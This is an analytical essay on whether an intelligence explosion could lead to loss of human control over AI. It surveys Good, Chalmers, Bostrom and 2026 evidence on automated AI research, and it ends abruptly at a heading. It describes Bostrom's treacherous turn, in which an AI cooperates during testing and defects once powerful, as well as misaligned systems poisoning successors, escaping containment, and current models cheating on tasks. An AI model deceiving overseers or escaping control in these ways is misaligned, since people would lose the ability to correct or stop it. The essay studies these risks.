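# Arguments Against the View That an Intelligence Explosion Could Lead to Loss of Control

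## The argument that self-improving AI could escape human control

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Many AI safety researchers think this process could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also think it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

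Skeptics of this argument reject or heavily discount at least one of its steps. They disagree about which step fails, and several take other dangers of AI seriously. The argument is about sixty years old and has changed a good deal since it was first stated.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make," provided it is "docile enough to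 tell us how to keep it under control."

People who quote the passage often leave out the condition, according to an essay on Gizmodo. The essay also points to Good's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good was hopeful about the machine, but his hope was conditional. He expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative. Much of the later literature concerns what happens if it is not.

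In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an explicit argument. He distinguished three levels of AI: at or above the level of an average human, more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that people will build the first, and that each level will lead to the next unless something intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The step to the third level depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

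The argument depends heavily on that thesis. If every generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows about a hundredfold in fifty generations. Chalmers also considered the case in which a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, intelligence never rises more than about 22 percent above its starting level. Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He still found the thesis plausible, and thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a choice by people, or by the AI systems themselves, not to build successors.

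Chalmers's version was also slow by current standards. He allowed decades for each step after human-level AI and wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him. His argument did not need the claim that the whole sequence might take a few years or less, but that claim is central to the present debate because speed determines how long people have to respond.

Good had left open what goals the machine would have. Chalmers leaned toward David Hume's view that a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is, and away from Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built a case for danger on a similar idea. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He added a claim of instrumental convergence, that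 very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and an AI whose goal is to make paper clips both do better with more computers and worse if someone switches them off. Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

Bostrom argues that developers could test such a system before releasing it and still miss the danger. He illustrates this with a scenario in an excerpt from the book, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, self-driving cars and military robots become safer over some decades as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in an isolated environment, finds that it behaves better as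 it gets smarter, and lets it out. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but it stops cooperating once it is strong enough that nobody can effectively oppose it. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn".

An AI could make a treacherous turn without having planned it in advance. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so it looks well behaved. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more fully. Good behavior in testing would look the same whether or not a turn was coming. This gives the argument its strength, but critics also object to it because it leaves unclear what evidence could ever count in an AI's favor.

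### The five premises

Put together, these strands give an argument with five premises:

1. AI takes over most AI research.
2. Progress in AI then accelerates sharply.
3. The result is AI far beyond people in abilities that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and the invention of new technology.
4. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.
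5. People fail to notice, correct or contain the misaligned systems in time.

If all five premises hold, people lose control. Premises 1 to 3 come from Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, and premises 4 and 5 describe how his condition that the machine be docile could fail. Advocates usually add that the danger deserves priority now in research, company policy and law. This practical claim also depends on how likely and how near the danger is, whether anything done today would reduce it, and what else the same effort could achieve.

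The argument needs all five of its premises, so a skeptic can doubt it without refuting any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, the total is about 3 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people can both find every step "possible" and still differ tenfold about the conclusion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) similarly analyzes a very fast version of the scenario as a chain of six conditions, and concludes that disagreements about the scenario are about which condition is implausible.

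### The case as it stood in 2026

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published the strongest current statement of the argument, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed it. So several of the people warning of an explosion work at companies that are trying to automate AI research.

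They focus on an intelligence explosion driven only by better algorithms, data and code, with the stock of chips unchanged, because it could happen faster. A company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate, around 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which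 gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ today.

That estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems, but they might well need to "think" for longer. Twenty million researchers would also not work twenty million times as fast as one, since they would duplicate each other's efforts and wait on each other's results. Still, even the lower end of the range would be a very large increase over present staffing. Chan and colleagues add that, after full automation, today's pace of efficiency gains would by itself multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

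Other technologies have helped improve themselves. Better computer chips, for instance, run better chip-design software, but this has not led to an explosion. Chan and colleagues answer that AI may differ because it could take over more of the work. As it replaces people in more research tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process.

They list four frictions that could stop the loop:

- **Diminishing returns:** new ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers add less.
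- **Computing power and data:** experiments need chips, and training needs data, whatever the number of researchers.
- **Tasks that resist automation:** a few jobs that only people can do could hold up everything else.
- **Slow processes:** a training run can take three months or more, and a larger workforce does not automatically shorten it.

The effect of diminishing returns depends mainly on the returns to research effort, a ratio that determines whether a growing research workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below. Chan and colleagues think the existing estimates favor acceleration, though these rest on limited data. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes is lacking. They conclude only that a coherent path to an explosion exists and that present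 evidence is consistent with it. They say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold that an explosion requires, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

Chan and colleagues see three kinds of risk in an intelligence explosion. One is that AI capabilities would advance faster than society can adapt. AI could speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it one person at a time. Attack and defense might keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital.

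Another risk is the loss of oversight and control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. Misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors, passing on aims that no one chose, or could break out of the environments meant to hold them. As a small example of such a breakout, Chan and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain.

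The remaining kind of risk is that checks on power erode. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can plan and act far better than the rest. A state that turned a modest lead in AI into a decisive military lead could escape that restraint, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. Automation would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs.

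The authors concede that AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it did so in general, which would give society time. They also accept that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. AI could accelerate safety research too, and if new capabilities spread quickly to many companies and countries, perhaps no one would gain a decisive lead. Skeptics make many of these points themselves, and the two sides disagree mostly about what should follow from the uncertainty.

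Chan and colleagues also support the five premises unevenly. They argue for premises 1 and 2 in detail. On premise 4, they say what misaligned systems could do if oversight lapsed and note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, but they do not try to show that superhuman systems would have dangerous aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts led by Bengio, provides part of the missing support. It explains that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior. This makes premise 4 credible as a possibility, but does not establish how often the gap between intended and actual aims would be dangerous.

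### Explosion, loss of control and extinction

Public discussion tends to run three things together that can occur separately.

An intelligence explosion could happen while developers kept control of the rapidly improving systems throughout, in which case premises 1 to 3 would be true and premise 4 or 5 false. The outcome could be excellent, with cures for diseases arriving decades early, or terrible, if the people in command used obedient machines to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats AI takeover as one of many challenges, including highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power and the governance of space. Most of these challenges would remain even if the control problem were solved.

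Humans could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively ceding it as loss of control. Companies and governments could hand decisions over to AI one by one over decades, at an ordinary pace of progress, until no one could take them back. Refuting premise 2 would therefore rule out the most sudden route to loss of control, but not slower ones.

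Human extinction is one extreme outcome of losing control of AI. Chan and colleagues mention it once in connection with loss of control, alongside the marginalization of humanity, as what could happen "at the extreme." *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that even where regaining control is impossible, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe, though it is likely to be worse than people would have chosen and to last indefinitely. An objection to the claim that AI will kill everyone can therefore succeed without refuting the claim that people could permanently lose their say over the future.

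The argument also does not depend on machines being conscious or hating people. Chalmers measured intelligence only by behavior in his argument, so a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had inner experience. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an early research group on the subject, dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. It warned instead that an AI might divert scarce resources that humans need to survive. Chalmers gave the example of an AI that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and wrote that people could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run. Objecting that machines have no feelings therefore does not answer the argument, though objecting that they have no aims of their own would challenge premise 4.

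### Denying a premise and denying the priority

The practical claim needs separate treatment because accepting or rejecting the premises doesn't settle it. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, doubts that a superintelligent system could quickly gain world-shaping power through new physical technology, because experiments take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. This is an objection to premise 3, or at least to the claim that such power would arrive quickly. Yet he calls the governance of AI agents urgent and wants strict limits on what they may do and know, at any level of capability. Someone could also accept all five premises but deny that the danger is a priority, because they think it is a century away or that nothing anyone does now would help.

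Those who defend prioritizing this risk rely heavily on the danger of waiting. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. It nevertheless favors preparing now, partly because new data may not settle the matter and an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wanted an option to slow down, which someone can support while thinking it will probably never be necessary.

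Skeptics differ in which premise they reject. Those who think people will keep doing the hardest parts of research reject premise 1. Economists and philosophers who expect ideas to get harder to find or computing power to run short, including the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), reject premise 2. Others reject premise 3 because they doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does, or that it readily converts into power. Those who reject premise 4 expect AI to have harmless aims or none of its own, and those who reject premise 5 trust testing, monitoring and ordinary engineering to catch the failures. Some critics oppose the practical claim because they think it draws attention from harms that AI is already doing, and others because they think slowing AI down would do more harm, through lost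 benefits, than it would prevent.

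## How much AI research AI now does, and whether that speeds progress

Good and Chalmers could only reason about machines doing AI research. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, so we can compare premise 1, that AI takes over most AI research, with what has happened so far. The figures rose very quickly during 2026. But most of them measure how much work AI does, while premise 2 is about how fast AI improves, which is harder to observe.

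### What the companies count

Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The second measure is closer to what premise 1 requires, since writing code is only part of research. By that measure, people were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work in August.

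Shares like these can rise even if AI takes over none of the work people already do. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves on a computer) make it easy to run checks and build tools that nobody would have bothered with before. If people kept doing all their previous work while agents added many small extra jobs, AI's share of the total would rise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Before June, it had used less agent effort than human labor. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas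 and results to pursue.

An agent can run for a day without achieving anything, so success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it estimated that the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported a rate of 79 percent for watching over training runs, but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

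OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed the tasks they give agents, and this could distort the trend. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate it.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, uses a measure that does not depend on what a company's staff choose to delegate. It gives people and AI models the same tasks, most of them in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years, and that the best models then had a horizon of about an hour.

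The growth has continued. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on a larger set of tasks, some of which take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially.

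A model with a horizon of ten hours, for example, would fail half the tasks that take a person ten hours. Models are also better at coding than at tasks that call for judgment. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognize success automatically. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

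METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR also found that models are improving on work that is hard to score, so this lag may not be permanent. But designing good tests of AI is part of AI research, and the models' failure at it suggests that premise 1 is further from being true than the coding figures alone would indicate.

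### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In a September 2026 note on a chart from Anthropic, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguished task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next, though people often treat it as evidence for all that follow.

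A researcher who hands a job to an agent has delegated it, but the agent has automated the job only if the researcher doesn't need to step in. Often the researcher does. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Usage figures measure only delegation. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates that this usage had recently been doubling at roughly that monthly rate. Part of the increase could come from more expensive models.

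There is also a gap between automating many research tasks and automating the whole research process. Narayanan argues that people keep the tasks that are hard to specify. An agent can probably learn a job if someone can describe it exactly and define success, but people still have to decide which problem is worth working on, or whether an odd result is a mistake or a discovery. These remaining tasks then take up more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the research can go. OpenAI expects the same, and adds that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

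To see how strong this effect could be, suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and each piece of research needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and would finish twice as much research, which is the most that faster coding could achieve. A reader made this point in response to a post by Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research from how much more code the company was producing. On these assumptions, code output could more than double only if some of the code was wasted. A much larger increase would mean either that the bottleneck is less strict or that much of the new code has little value, and the amount of code alone is not enough to tell which.

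The evidence on whether people are keeping the hard-to-specify work is mixed. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This supports Narayanan, although the measure counts text, and a decision that shapes months of research may take only a paragraph to write down. Chan and colleagues cite contrary evidence that, in some situations, AI already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, so AI does not yet do all of even the well-specified work.

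Even if AI automated the whole research process, it might increase output without speeding up progress by much. Narayanan calls this the "production-progress paradox". Scientists publish far more papers than they did decades ago, but by many accounts scientific progress has not risen to match and may even have slowed.

The same can happen in software. If a firm ordered its programmers to make twice as many changes to its code, they would probably find a way, but no one could tell from the count alone whether the extra changes were useful.

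The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimated that AI increased the number of lines of code written more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases. Somebody still has to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and find users who want the result. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), which discusses their study, describes something similar in economics, where researchers are not posting vastly more new papers online.

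This evidence is a reason not to measure progress by the amount of code written, but it doesn't establish that AI research works the same way. A software company needs customers, and it doesn't gain them just because code has become easier to produce. An AI company can benefit from a better training method without selling it, by using it on its own next model.

### Whether AI is improving faster

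The best evidence that AI research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

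The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making the later rise look steeper, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

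METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. If both judgments are right, AI's contribution to research is now speeding up progress as well as increasing output, at least in one company and on one kind of task. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, so progress can evidently double while people still do the most important work.

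Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of possible bottlenecks. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the less cautious private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

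The writer and technologist Ramez Naam asked *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in an essay on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. The question was fair, because the acceleration was hard to see from outside. Even Mowshowitz, who is alarmed by METR's findings, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. METR's researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration when they began, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

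*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times as much research labor. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows only at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration, and might have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. The estimate of ten also allows for the easiest ideas being found first. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

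Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

A different question, asked at OpenAI, suggests a much smaller speedup. The median researcher there would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes. A team could lose that many people and still do as much as it did without agents if agents raised each person's output by about two thirds. If they raised it tenfold, the team could lose 90 percent. The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company, and few people want to give up their colleagues. Even so, the gap between the two answers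 shows how poorly anyone can yet measure how much AI speeds up researchers.

### Mathematical results and new ideas

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, beginning in September with OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but denies that they demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration. He also disagrees with the many people who took them as a sign that AI would soon surpass human thought in general.

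Klainerman points out that several different achievements are called self-improvement. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The newer AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. In both cases people supplied the goal and designed the framework. He compares AI's contributions to AI research with attempts to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts of a cell, but in seventy years they have not produced parts that keep one another going. He argues that AI may likewise improve many components of AI research without forming a self-sustaining process.

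Klainerman also doubts that training toward a goal can produce new concepts. He argues that the great changes in science did not come from moving faster within an existing framework, and he asks what measure of success could have led a system from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. His example from mathematics is the equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots could solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. In Klainerman's view, AI could get very good at producing proofs like Abel's without being able to create a theory like Galois's. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will make the advances in AI that need new ideas.

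His argument counts against inferring an explosion from mathematical proofs, but it is less effective against premise 2, which does not require a process that runs without people. AI progress could accelerate sharply while researchers still contributed the occasional new concept, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a milder version of this is already happening. It is also unclear whether better AI requires new concepts like those Galois introduced. If most improvement comes from refining known methods, a system that could only refine them would still improve AI substantially.

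The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, makes roughly that case in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). A reader who uses AI at work every day saw nothing like the progress Patel described, and Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit Patel's videos. But GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and Patel thinks AI that was good at AI research, even if it was good at little else, could produce that much progress in a single year. AI would then not need general ability at the start, because the acceleration would produce it.

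This depends on whether AI research is the kind of work that AI learns easily. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague aims into measures a system can pursue without gaming them, which is close to Narayanan's point about hard-to-specify tasks. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Methods developed for one narrow purpose have also been useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it proved just as good for generating text and images.

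Wu also argued that defining good measures takes data and training environments, and that Patel skipped this difficulty by saying AI would automate the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine learning researchers do that work without being experts in other subjects, so an AI that replaced them could do it too.

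The study gives good reason to doubt the claim that every advance needs a conceptual revolution. But it covers only the first stage of training and only public data, and later stages rely more on tasks and feedback designed for particular kinds of work. The transformer is also a favorable example. People remember it because it generalized, and there is no similar record of methods that improved only one score.

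### Earlier predictions and the gaps that remain

Events in 2026 have tested some of the claims skeptics made in 2025. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, wrote that every experiment in AI self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then leveled off. He saw no acceleration and took rising costs as a sign of diminishing returns.

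This has done badly as a forecast. Time horizons have kept lengthening, and METR found the kind of acceleration that El Louadi had said was missing. His evidence also had weaknesses at the time. He calculated the smooth line on his main chart from the growth of computing power and a standard formula linking computing power to performance, rather than measuring it directly, so it could not have shown a speedup that came from better methods. He also cited shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent.

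El Louadi had a stronger point when he observed that people had conceived every major new design of recent years. METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests that this had not changed much by October 2026. A skeptic also does not need to predict that AI will stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned against treating the widespread disappointment with GPT-5 that year as support for their view. Their view concerns how technology affects society and allows for AI that improves itself.

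Of the gaps Narayanan identified, the gap between delegating tasks and automating them has narrowed most. OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months, although agents working without help still failed at more than half of the longer tasks. The gap between automating tasks and automating the whole process has narrowed less, and the published shares of code and work completed do not show how much of the remaining work is essential. METR has measured faster progress at one company, using mostly non-public evidence.

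Nobody has publicly measured the last two steps. Recursive self-improvement would require the models that AI helped build to speed up work on their successors by more than earlier models did, and an explosion would require those gains to keep compounding. METR's figure is an average over about a year, so it cannot show whether the speedup is growing. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the speedup is growing, but describes this as a naive extrapolation. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, because outsiders need those figures to estimate whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

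## Whether diminishing returns or scarce computing would stop an explosion

Even if AI did all AI research, progress would not necessarily accelerate. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but further improvements may become harder to find, and the extra researchers would need computing power to test their ideas. Premise 2, that progress accelerates sharply, depends on which of these effects grows faster. Skeptics and advocates now mostly use the same equation to argue about this, so much of their disagreement is about the values of a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

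### Thorstad's case for slowing growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of such growth needs very strong evidence, partly because growth that looks explosive often levels off. In a well-known 1960 model, world population reached infinity by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

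Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI progress to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry's research effort grew about eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that using AI systems as researchers would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

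He also expects bottlenecks, because the parts of a process that cannot speed up limit the whole. Factories, mines and power supplies take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Finally, he doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that the intelligence of computers rose as much. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

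Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, before people had used up the easy discoveries, cannot show that the pattern would hold through many rounds of improvement. The example also concerns skill at designing machines, while the thesis is about intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

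Bostrom's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that "recalcitrance", the design effort each unit of improvement takes, falls as a system becomes more capable. He cited the history of computing, where capacity had doubled about every 18 months under what he took to be roughly constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, so Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

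These criticisms are persuasive, because neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave good evidence that growth would keep accelerating. Thorstad's own argument that growth would slow is less convincing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. When a player's rating rises steadily, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so whether the gains look linear or exponential depends on the scale. Progress can also speed up while ideas get harder to find, if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

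### The growth equation

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, sets out the model that most recent studies use, which comes from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from each unit of computing, and let L be the number of researchers. The rate at which A grows is then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth of A slow down over time.

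Full automation changes this, because the number of AI researchers then depends on A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. With a fixed stock of chips C, L equals C × A. Substituting this into the equation and combining the constants into one, k, gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(λ − β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research effort, λ/β, are above 1. If they are exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

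The symbol r means different things in different papers. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the first is 1.5 and the second is 1.2.

The equation weakens Thorstad's best example, Moore's law. When progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so the ratio is around 5. If chips had done all the research on better chips, a ratio that high would have meant strong acceleration, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. The figure does not apply directly to AI, because the effort includes spending on equipment as well as labor, but it shows that diminishing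 returns alone do not make growth fade.

### Two worked cases

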